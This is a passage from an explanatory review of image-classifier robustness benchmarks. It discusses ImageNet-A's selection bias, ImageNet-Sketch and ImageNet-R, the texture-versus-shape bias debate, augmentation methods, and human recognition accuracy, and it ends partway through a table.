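Different classifiers share many errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers on the ordinary test images. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) measured how often the weaker model of a pair was right when the better one was wrong. This happened on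 less than 9% of all images for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

These figures allow a rough prediction for ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 gets about 24 of every 100 ordinary ImageNet images wrong. If a weaker model gets at most 9 of those 24 right, it would score at most 38% on a set of ResNet-50's errors. If it gets at most 5 right, it would score at most 21%. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two smaller networks of the same design, scored much lower on ImageNet-A, at 1.15% and 1.87%.

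The strict filter probably explains much of the difference. When ResNet-50 narrowly misses the correct class, a slightly different network may well get it right. The ten crops and the 15% limit remove most of these narrow misses and leave the photographs on which ResNet-50 was far from the right answer. Similar networks therefore fail almost completely partly because the filter was so strict, and they would have scored higher with a more lenient one.

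### The original results

Hendrycks and colleagues tested about 30 networks, mostly from 2012 to 2020. The table gives the top-1 accuracies of some of them. Later models, especially those trained on much larger collections of images, score far higher.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50, retrained from scratch | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
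| ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

The retrained ResNet-50 has the same design and training images as the networks in the filter, but its training started from different random values. It served as the baseline because the filter kept only photographs that its own networks got wrong, so those networks would have scored zero.

The researchers first tried data augmentation, altering the training images to make them more varied. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, helped most, raising accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Several methods that had worked well against noise and blur helped little. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, raised accuracy only to 3.8%.

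Extra training data helped somewhat more. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, roughly ten times as many images as the usual version, and training on it beforehand added 9 points. The kind of data also mattered, as a ResNet-50 first trained to recognise types of scene, such as kitchens and beaches, scored only 1.56%.

The largest gains came from changes to the network's design. Res2Net modifies the building blocks of a ResNet, and DeiT is a vision transformer, a type of network that does not use the convolutions ResNets depend on. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were a promising route to robustness. This is plausible, but their comparison favours architecture because they tested the effect of data on a ResNet-50, the same design they had used for filtering. A network with a different design shares fewer of ResNet-50's errors, which gives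 it an advantage on ImageNet-A even if it is no better at recognising objects. DeiT's training also included heavy augmentation of a kind that had added about 4 points to a ResNet's score.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the baseline ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A (about 6,000 photographs, or 30 per class on average) and tested it on the other 20%. Its top-1 accuracy stayed below 2% and its top-5 accuracy below 5%. By contrast, ResNet-152 gained 10 points on ObjectNet when only its last layer was retrained, on eight photographs per class.

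One possible reason is that ObjectNet's photographs share features a network can adapt to, such as phone cameras and domestic rooms. ImageNet-A's photographs have little in common except that ResNet-50 got them wrong, and the limit of 15 per confusion was set to spread them over many kinds of error. Learning that one Persian cat is not a lynx does not help with a cat that looks like a candle. The result counts against the idea that a single superficial difference, such as image quality, causes the low scores. It does not show that ResNet-50 cannot learn to classify such photographs, because 30 unusual examples of a class are few.

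### Types of failure

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues described several recurring kinds of error. One was applying a label too broadly. The networks applied "sundial" to various metal objects and "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, to thin lines radiating from a point. They applied "tricycle" to bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" to keyboards and calculators.

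Another is to predict an object that often appears with the background. Nails tend to appear with wood in ImageNet's photographs, so wood alone could lead to the prediction "nail". The networks also associated snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys.

Colour and texture also misled the networks. One network labelled a photograph "banana" with high confidence but gave the correct answer after the researchers changed the colours. Some errors followed no obvious pattern. For different pictures of an American alligator swimming, the answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

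The researchers illustrated these errors with heatmaps. Basart (2021), one of ImageNet-A's makers, explains in the thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* that the method traces the network's answer back to the image, colouring areas red if they counted for the answer and blue if they counted against it. Li and colleagues made heatmaps for 100 photographs chosen at random from ImageNet-A. In about 70% of the photographs that the network got wrong, the areas behind the answer did not overlap the object at all. Clutter and the small size of many objects account for some of these errors.

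None of this shows how common each type of failure is, because ImageNet-A has labels for the objects but not for the reasons a network might miss them. *ImageNet-X* (2022) points out this limitation. For that dataset, people annotated ordinary ImageNet images for properties such as pose, size, lighting and partial concealment, so that researchers could count how often each one accompanies errors.

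Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, attribute classifiers' errors on ImageNet-A to texture bias, the tendency to classify by surface pattern more than by shape. They gave a ResNet-50 about 363,000 synthetic images of 56 textures, such as grids and fluff, and recorded which object classes it chose for each texture. For every photograph in ImageNet-A, they then found the texture whose images produced the most similar response in the network. For more than 90% of the photographs, that texture was not the typical one for the object's true class.

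The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method infers the texture from the network's predictions. If a network labels a photograph of a beetle "honeycomb", the method will tend to assign the photograph a texture that usually produces that label. A ResNet-50 gets nearly all of ImageNet-A wrong by design, so a mismatch between the inferred texture and the true class is almost inevitable, whether or not texture caused the error. The inferred texture fitted the network's wrong label, and not the true class, in at most 60% of cases, and a misleading texture does not readily explain the rest.

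Hoak and colleagues checked their method against human judgement. Ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for each image and agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the images came from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, where the network is mostly right, so the check does not cover the misclassified photographs in ImageNet-A.

An experiment in *Natural Adversarial Examples* also suggests that texture is not the main cause. If it were, training a network to rely less on texture should raise its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network trained on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks, which makes texture a poor guide to the class. Its accuracy was only 0.13 points above the baseline.

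The role of the background may depend on the type of model. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) describes a similar test set for object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. Seven detectors did poorly on it. They were overly sensitive to local texture, but changing the background made little difference.

### The selection objection

ImageNet-A includes only photographs that the classifier failed to recognise and people found clear. This selection rule would produce a gap between people and classifiers even if they were equally good.

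Suppose that a person and a classifier each identify 90% of 10,000 photographs correctly and make their errors independently. The classifier gets 1,000 wrong, and the person recognises 900 of these. If researchers keep only those 900, the classifier scores 0% and the person 100%. If they instead keep the photographs that the person got wrong and the classifier got right, the scores are reversed. ImageNet-A is biased in the same direction as the first selection, but it is a less extreme case, since the students who checked the photographs already had a proposed label for each, and the dataset's makers put human accuracy at about 90%, not 100%.

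The choice of classes also affects the comparison with people. ImageNet-A leaves out similar pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which makes every remaining error more striking but also removes the fine distinctions that caused many of the human annotator's errors on ImageNet.

Russakovsky and colleagues show a photograph of the opposite kind, which GoogLeNet classified correctly and a person would find very difficult. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) reports that people and a network each recognised some noisy and blurred images that the other missed. According to *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), classifiers tend to make the same mistakes as each other but different ones from people. When errors differ in this way, researchers can build a test that favours either people or classifiers.

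A study of cropped photographs shows how much it can matter whether images are chosen using people's mistakes or a classifier's. Ullman and colleagues cropped or coarsened photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. They then measured the "recognition gap", the drop in the share of correct answers at that point. If 90% of people recognised the object just before it and 20% just after, the gap was 0.7. The average gap was 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for computer vision algorithms on the same images. Ullman and colleagues inferred that human vision uses features that the algorithms lack.

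But they had chosen the images at the point where people fail. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with a neural network instead of people, shrinking each photograph until the network failed. The network's gap on these images was 0.99. An earlier study by Srivastava and colleagues, which also used a machine to select images, found a small gap for people. The apparent difference between human and machine vision had depended on whether the researchers picked images using people's failures or a machine's. The experiment measures how suddenly recognition breaks down, not how often it succeeds, so it does not show that the gap between people and classifiers on ImageNet-A would disappear under a fairer selection.

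Results for other networks answer part of the objection. DenseNet-121, Res2Net and DeiT were not used to filter the photographs, yet even DeiT-base got more than 70% of them wrong. If the photographs were hard only because of quirks of ResNet-50, these networks should have scored close to their usual accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to consider the shared failures a discovery, because in an earlier language test, even a weaker model did not reliably fail on questions that another model had got wrong. *ImageNet-X* also reports similar types of failure in models with different designs and amounts of training data. The photographs therefore expose weaknesses that many ImageNet classifiers shared. The objection still applies to the comparison with people, because their errors were not used to select the photographs.

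The filtering also does not make the test equally hard for all models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined this with language models, where they could repeat the filtering many times. They filtered four test sets with each of 18 models and tested all 18 on each result. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests for almost all the models. On one test of logical inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Except for the weakest models, a model typically fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same underlying model. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues advise against using the filtering model's own score to judge how hard a test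 is.

ImageNet-A shows signs of the same effect. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes. Models weaker than ResNet-50 all scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, about what random guessing among 200 classes would give. Above ResNet-50's level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose steeply, and among the most accurate models, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 on ImageNet-A. On the test sets made without filtering, accuracy initially dropped less, but later models regained it more slowly.

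They compare this with Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning about text. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. So a filtered test can be very hard for the models of its time but not for later ones.

Filtering also narrows what a test covers. Bowman and Dahl argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that removing everything a model already does well can remove whole skills that the task requires, and does not ensure that the remaining examples test the intended ability. A high score on ImageNet-A therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will do well on the ordinary photographs that the filter discarded, so researchers need to report accuracy on both.

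The human check is harder to replace. In the experiments by Phang and colleagues, stronger filters tended to select more examples whose labels people disagreed on, and some of those labels may have been wrong. Without the graduate students, ImageNet-A would probably have contained many mislabelled and unrecognisable photographs, since classifiers get those wrong too. But because the students judged whether each photograph was clear, they also removed correctly labelled ones that people find hard. A fairer procedure would confirm the label from other evidence, such as further photographs of the same animal, and keep the photograph however unclear it looked. It would then test people who had not seen the photograph before.

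## ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R: drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain renditions, which are depictions of an object in another medium, such as a drawing, painting, toy, sculpture or tattoo. The pictures were chosen by medium, without using a classifier, so the selection objection to ImageNet-A does not apply. On the black-and-white drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was 12%, compared with about 57% on ordinary ImageNet images. On the more varied renditions of ImageNet-R, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 56 percentage points. A popular explanation for such losses is texture bias, but several research groups have disputed the main experiment behind it.

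### Why a change of medium tests shape

A pencil drawing of an elephant keeps the outline and the arrangement of trunk, ears and legs, but leaves out the colour, most of the wrinkled skin and usually the savannah. A painting may keep the colour but replaces the skin texture with brushstrokes, and a plush toy replaces it with fabric. People can still name the animal, so shape must be enough for them. A classifier that depended on skin texture or savannah would fail. ImageNet's training set contains few paintings or drawings because of its "photos only" rule.

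Drawings also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to texture, such as large areas of blank paper, thin black lines and little shading. A low score on drawings could therefore mean that the classifier relies on texture, or only that it does badly on any image unlike its training images.

### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues collected 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same number per class as in its validation set. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and took 100 images per class. They then deleted irrelevant images and those showing a similar but different class. If fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50.

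Because of these copies, the set has fewer than 50,000 distinct drawings. More seriously, it includes all of ImageNet's dog breeds. Hendrycks and colleagues, who made ImageNet-R, considered similar breeds difficult even for annotators to tell apart in renditions. Some drawings probably have too little detail for anyone to identify the class. Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) found in *SEVA* that both people and models gave a wider variety of labels to sketches drawn in four seconds than to those drawn in 32.

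Wang and colleagues wanted the drawings in order to test a training method, patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR), which discourages a network from relying on small patches of the image. The early layers of a network compute features for each patch. PAR adds a second classifier that tries to name the object from one patch at a time. Training improves this patch classifier, but it also adjusts the early layers to make the patch classifier fail. The main network is trained to minimise

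loss on the whole image − λ × average loss of the patch classifier

Here the loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the class can't be predicted from any single patch, the later layers have to combine information from several.

The researchers continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with PAR for five passes through the ImageNet photographs. Top-1 accuracy on the drawings rose from 12.0% to 13.1%, and top-5 accuracy from 24.8% to 26.3%. HEX, an earlier method with a similar aim, reached 12.9% top-1 and 26.5% top-5. The best variant of PAR, which also used altered copies of the training images, reached 15.0% top-1.

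Both versions of AlexNet classified 5,025 drawings correctly. Only the original was right on another 1,098, and only the PAR version was right on another 1,617. The method therefore changed the outcome for about 2,700 drawings, with a net gain of only 519.

The original AlexNet mistook a stethoscope for a hook, a tricycle for a safety pin and an Afghan hound for a mop. The PAR version classified all three correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that AlexNet responded to a local pattern in each case, such as a curve shaped like a hook. The PAR version made other errors, such as mistaking keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles.

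Of these hand-picked examples, only the mop is clearly a confusion of texture. The hook and the safety pin are confusions of shape, in which a small piece of the outline resembled another object. A classifier can thus rely too much on local detail without relying on texture, and this distinction later became central to the dispute over texture bias.

The ImageNet-Sketch paper tests no design newer than AlexNet on the drawings. Taori and colleagues later ran their large collection of models on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R and found similar trends.

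### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes for which renditions were easy to find, so "strawberry" was a better candidate than "radiator". They also wanted classes distinct enough that an error would be a gross one, as in ImageNet-A, but they did not apply this rule strictly. The list has about 30 dog breeds, including the toy poodle and the standard poodle.

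Most of the pictures came from Flickr. The researchers searched for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "video game". Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then picked out the pictures that matched the class, such as those among the results for "lighthouse cartoon" that did show a lighthouse. Graduate students then removed pictures with a wrong label or more than one correct label.

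Hendrycks and colleagues also added drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. They left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. The two test sets therefore overlap, and a model that does well on the shared drawings will gain on both. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 images per class, so these drawings can make up at most about a third of ImageNet-R.

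ImageNet-R is a less pure test of shape than ImageNet-Sketch. A painting can keep an animal's colours, and a photograph of a plush toy has natural light and shadow. Renditions can also distort shape, as cartoons do when they enlarge the head and eyes. ImageNet-R therefore tests whether a classifier can recognise objects despite many changes in appearance, including the loss of natural texture.

Training ResNet-50 first on the larger ImageNet-21K reduced its error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%, which is not surprising if the additional images were also photographs. Adding self-attention instead, a component that helps a network relate distant parts of an image, reduced the error to 63.2%. Larger networks did better, with error rates of 58.7% for ResNet-152 and 57.5% for a large ResNeXt-101. These results are from 2020, and later models trained on web images have much lower error rates.

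### The cue-conflict experiment

Image classifiers can evidently label much of ImageNet correctly without recognising whole shapes. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image and not the spatial relations between distant patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the standard ResNet-50. This was one of the results that did not fit what researchers commonly believed until the late 2010s, that classifiers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

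In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which cue classifiers use. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, include AlexNet and ResNet-50.) They first showed silhouettes and edge drawings to people and to four networks. People did much better, especially on the edge drawings. But the researchers recognised that the networks had never trained on anything like a sketch, so the result did not show which cue they normally used. Results on ImageNet-Sketch are ambiguous for the same reason.

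The researchers therefore made images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example shows a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 classified it as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

The full set has 1,280 such images in 16 categories, made from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. All four networks had classified every source picture correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Their instructions were to identify the object they saw, with no mention of shape or texture.

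The researchers counted only the answers that matched one of the two cues, and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

To test whether the training images caused the difference, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Texture no longer indicates the class in this version, called Stylized-ImageNet. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 10.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on it. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same network design can therefore learn to prefer shape when texture isn't useful.

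The network trained only on repainted images had a top-1 accuracy of 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, well below the usual 76.1%. A network trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary photographs reached 76.7%.

If texture bias causes the errors on renditions, training with repainted images should also help on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding them cut ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 58.5%, so most of the error remained. The improvement also doesn't prove that texture bias caused the errors. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cite earlier work in which repainted training images may have made networks more robust for reasons unrelated to shape bias.

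### Objections to the experiment

One objection is that the cue-conflict images contain more texture than shape. Style transfer covers the background too, so a cat filled with elephant skin is also surrounded by it. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes a test in which researchers replaced the background with white and then restored it step by step. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of background restored. It also rose with the size of the object, whose textured area grows faster than the length of its outline.

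Burgert and colleagues add that the textures also carry colour, and that some contain pieces of shape. For example, Geirhos and colleagues had counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a recognisable outline. Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the response screen influenced people, because its silhouette icons may have encouraged them to match by shape when they were unsure.

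Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can recognise both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. Each of the 88 participants completed 100 classification tasks per benchmark. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shape and 0.29 on texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People may have chosen shape so often partly because they could not tell what the texture was.

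Another problem is that the formula discards answers that match neither cue, so a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. AlexNet, for example, had the highest shape bias of the four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, yet it could name only 12% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch.

Kim and colleagues also object to scoring only the 16 categories. When they allowed all of ImageNet's classes, the average ImageNet-trained CNN named the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in most of them.

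They built a replacement set from 20 groups of ImageNet classes. Ten have a distinctive shape, such as the hourglass, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. Each image shows only the shape or only the texture. The CNNs named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. These figures come from different objects, so the difference between them doesn't measure texture bias. But the CNNs must make some use of shape to reach 46% when choosing from all of ImageNet's classes.

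### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that the cue-conflict experiment measures the wrong thing. It shows which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes, but in ordinary photographs they indicate the same class. To measure how much a network depends on a cue, the team removed that cue and recorded the drop in accuracy.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

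- To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the pictures for 0.2 seconds each and chose from a list of written names instead of icons. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and some of the models kept. CLIP is the model trained on captioned web images.

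| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Modern training methods removed much of the weakness without changing the network's design.

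The 6 by 6 shuffle leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide. A BagNet limited to patches of 33 pixels had a top-5 accuracy of 86% on ordinary ImageNet images, so pieces of that size usually contain enough information to identify the object. ResNet-50's sharp drop in accuracy suggests that, unlike a BagNet, it needs structures that extend beyond one piece. Some of the loss may instead come from the artificial edges that shuffling creates where the pieces meet, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge.

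The alterations differ in strength, which weakens the comparison. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both would lose more from the shuffle. The experiment is more convincing as a comparison between people and networks, since both saw the same altered pictures. ResNet-50 with basic training depended more than people did on all four properties.

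Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the difference in strength. They described every picture by a fixed set of measurements that involved no neural network. They then calculated how well these measurements separate the 16 categories:

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

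An alteration that makes the categories harder to tell apart lowers J. The damage it does is

damage = 1 − (J after the alteration / J before)

A value of 0 means that the categories are as distinct as before, and higher values mean more damage. The researchers blurred pictures to remove texture and warped them like a rubber sheet to disrupt shape, varying the strength of each effect. At similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under the blur. They concluded that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, contrary to Burgert and colleagues.

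The correction may not have produced the new result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. They replaced shuffling with warping, which avoids artificial edges, and replaced the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. In a preliminary test that used one strength of each and did not try to match the damage, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. For example, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under the blur and 72% under the warping. An ordinary blur also weakens outlines. Burgert and colleagues found that it left 66% of the shape information, compared with 80% for their edge-preserving filter. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore be a loss of fine shape.

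The dispute remains open, partly because there is no agreed boundary between texture and local shape. For example, feathers that each have a shape form a texture when they cover a wing. Either account can explain the errors on renditions, since an artist who draws an owl in ten lines leaves out the texture of the plumage and also simplifies the small contours of the beak and claws. The evidence is stronger for the broader claim that older ImageNet classifiers relied on local detail of some kind much more than people do.

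### AugMix and DeepAugment

If a classifier relies too much on local detail, varying that detail during training might help. Hendrycks and colleagues tested two methods of data augmentation that do this. One of them, AugMix, applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting a photograph or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results.

DeepAugment, which they introduced in the same paper as ImageNet-R, makes stranger pictures. It passes a photograph through a second neural network whose normal task is to output a picture, and damages that network on the way. The steps are:

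1. Take a network trained to compress images or to sharpen them.
2. Alter its internal weights at random, for instance by setting some to zero or reversing their signs.
3. Pass the photograph through the network, and disturb the signals between its layers in similar ways.
4. Save the distorted picture with its original label.

The pictures have odd colours, smears and patterns, but the object usually stays recognisable and in the same place. The classifier then trains on the original photographs together with one distorted copy from the compression network and one from the sharpening network. Training the second network turned out to be unnecessary. A version that used networks with random weights worked about as well, with an error of 57.6% on ImageNet-R compared with 57.8% for the trained version.

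The table compares the main methods on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. All the networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training | Error on ordinary images | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Repainted images | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
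| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

Using both methods together raised top-1 accuracy on the renditions from 36.1% to 46.8% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs. The two methods seem to complement each other, since their combined gain of 10.7 points is close to the sum of their separate gains. They also raised the accuracy of a larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 42.5% to 52.1%.

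The gap between two test sets can be a poor measure of progress. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, reduced the gap from 56.0 to 43.5 points, more than any other method in the table. But the classifier's error went up on both sets, and the gap shrank because the increase was much larger on ordinary photographs than on renditions.

Hendrycks and colleagues saw the success of augmentation as support for the texture account, because the two methods that distort texture helped most. Both also alter colours, edges and small contours, so their success fits the local-shape account equally well.

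### The dispute over synthetic distortions

These results conflicted with Taori and colleagues' broad conclusion about synthetic and natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues called the results clear evidence that training on synthetic distortions can help with natural shifts.

Taori and colleagues responded by adding ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the DeepAugment models to their own tests, and they confirmed the gain. On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 trained with both methods scored 10.2 points higher than expected from its ordinary ImageNet accuracy, and a ResNeXt-101 scored 11.2 points higher. DeepAugment gave no such benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

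Hendrycks and colleagues had also found that the benefit depends on the test. They built several other test sets, including one of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and one of shopfronts from Google Street View, which classifiers had to sort into 20 types of business. The classifiers trained on pictures of shopfronts in North America, where ResNet-50's error was 27.2%, and were then tested on pictures from France.

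| Test set | Main difference from the training images | ResNet-50's error | Error with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Medium | 63.9% | 53.2% (both methods) |
| Blurry photographs | Sharpness | 58.7% | 51.7% (both methods) |
| ImageNet-A | Chosen from ResNet-50's errors | 97.8% | 96.1% (both methods) |
| French shopfronts | Country | 56.7% | 55.4% (AugMix), 59.1% (DeepAugment) |

As Hendrycks and colleagues argued, augmentation helped when the shift altered the picture's surface appearance. French shopfronts differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and distorting a photograph of an American pharmacy does not make it look like a French one. The same reasoning probably explains the result on ObjectNet, because a distorted photograph of an upright chair still shows an upright chair. The reason is less obvious for ImageNetV2, but its photographs differ only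 slightly from the originals, so augmentation has no large change in appearance to correct.

The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how to generalise from the facts. Taori and colleagues asked whether a good average score across many synthetic distortions predicts robustness to natural shifts in general, and found that it mostly does not. Their analysis did not rule out that particular distortions predict particular natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues found such cases, but also reported that no method they tested helped consistently across all their test sets.

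Taori and colleagues' analysis of ImageNet-R offers evidence for both positions. Across all models with some special training, robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur had a correlation of only 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation rose to 0.76 when they left out the adversarially trained models and those trained on extra data. In this narrower group, which includes the models trained with augmentation, a synthetic test predicted performance on renditions well.

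The groups' results for adversarial training also differ. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it made a ResNet-50 less accurate on renditions. Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training, combined with a component that removes noise from the network's features, raised a different network's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 5.7 points. The most accurate model trained only on ImageNet's images, at 57.8%, also used adversarial examples in its training. Its underlying design was more accurate on ordinary photographs than the ResNeXt-101 used with DeepAugment, so comparing the two models does not show which training method is better. Some models trained on a billion Instagram images were more accurate still, but Instagram also has many renditions.

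## How accurately people recognise the same images

The argument against the human-level claim depends on people recognising the objects that classifiers miss, which they generally do if they have enough time. In a laboratory test with cropped photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet, people who could look for ten seconds were right nearly 100% of the time. But there is no single human score to compare with a model's. On another selection of ObjectNet photographs, people who saw each one for a twentieth of a second and then typed a name for the object were right 71% of the time. A second group did the same task without a time limit and scored 94%.

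### The original estimates

Barbu and colleagues' preliminary figure of about 95% human accuracy on ObjectNet came from only seven annotators. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated about 90% for ImageNet-A but did not say how many graduate students or photographs the estimate was based on. The papers that introduced ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R report no human accuracy.

People did less well in a later test on ImageNet-A-Plus, a version of ImageNet-A that Li and colleagues made by cropping the photographs by hand to leave only the object. Two trained annotators had top-1 accuracies of 79.5% and 76.7%, well above the classifiers of the time but well below 90%. The cropping may explain part of the difference, because it removes surroundings that could help people identify a blurred or half-hidden object, though it also spares them the search for a small one.

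The uncertainty about human accuracy makes little difference for the classifiers of 2019 and 2020, most of which scored below 10% on ImageNet-A. But a model that scores 85% would be below human level on one estimate and above it on the other.

### Viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see an object to recognise it. The team, which included several of ObjectNet's makers, took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, spread evenly over 50 household classes, and cropped each one to the object. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for ten seconds, followed immediately by a mask, a scrambled pattern that disrupts further processing of the image. They then had to pick one of 50 names, a task known as a forced choice, with no time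 limit. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 2%.

The team removed 229 photographs for problems such as wrong labels or bad crops. That left 200,382 judgements by 2,647 workers on 4,771 photographs. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, and nobody was meant to see the same photograph twice.

The minimum viewing time of a photograph is the shortest flash at which at least half of the participants name the object correctly. If two of seven people recognise a hammer at 50 milliseconds and five do at 100, the photograph's minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds. Photographs with short times tend to show typical examples of their class, while those with long times more often show objects that are unusual, badly lit or partly hidden.

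Seven people are too few to give a precise figure for any one photograph. If 60% of all people would recognise a photograph at 100 milliseconds, there is still about a 29% chance that fewer than half of a random sample of seven would, and the photograph would then be assigned too long a viewing time. Averages over hundreds of photographs are much more reliable.

With ten seconds to look, the online workers were right about 90% of the time. To check how much distraction and poor equipment mattered, the team brought 12 people into a laboratory and showed each 200 of the photographs. Their accuracy at ten seconds was nearly 100%, even on the photographs with the longest minimum viewing times. At 17 milliseconds, they were half as accurate as the online workers, probably because many home monitors leave an image on the screen for longer than intended.

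The models also chose from 50 classes. Mayo and colleagues retrained most of them on ImageNet photographs of those classes, but not CLIP. The table shows accuracy on the ObjectNet photographs, grouped by how long people needed to see each one to recognise it.

| Minimum viewing time for people | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 trained on 940 million images | CLIP (large version) |
|---|---|---|---|
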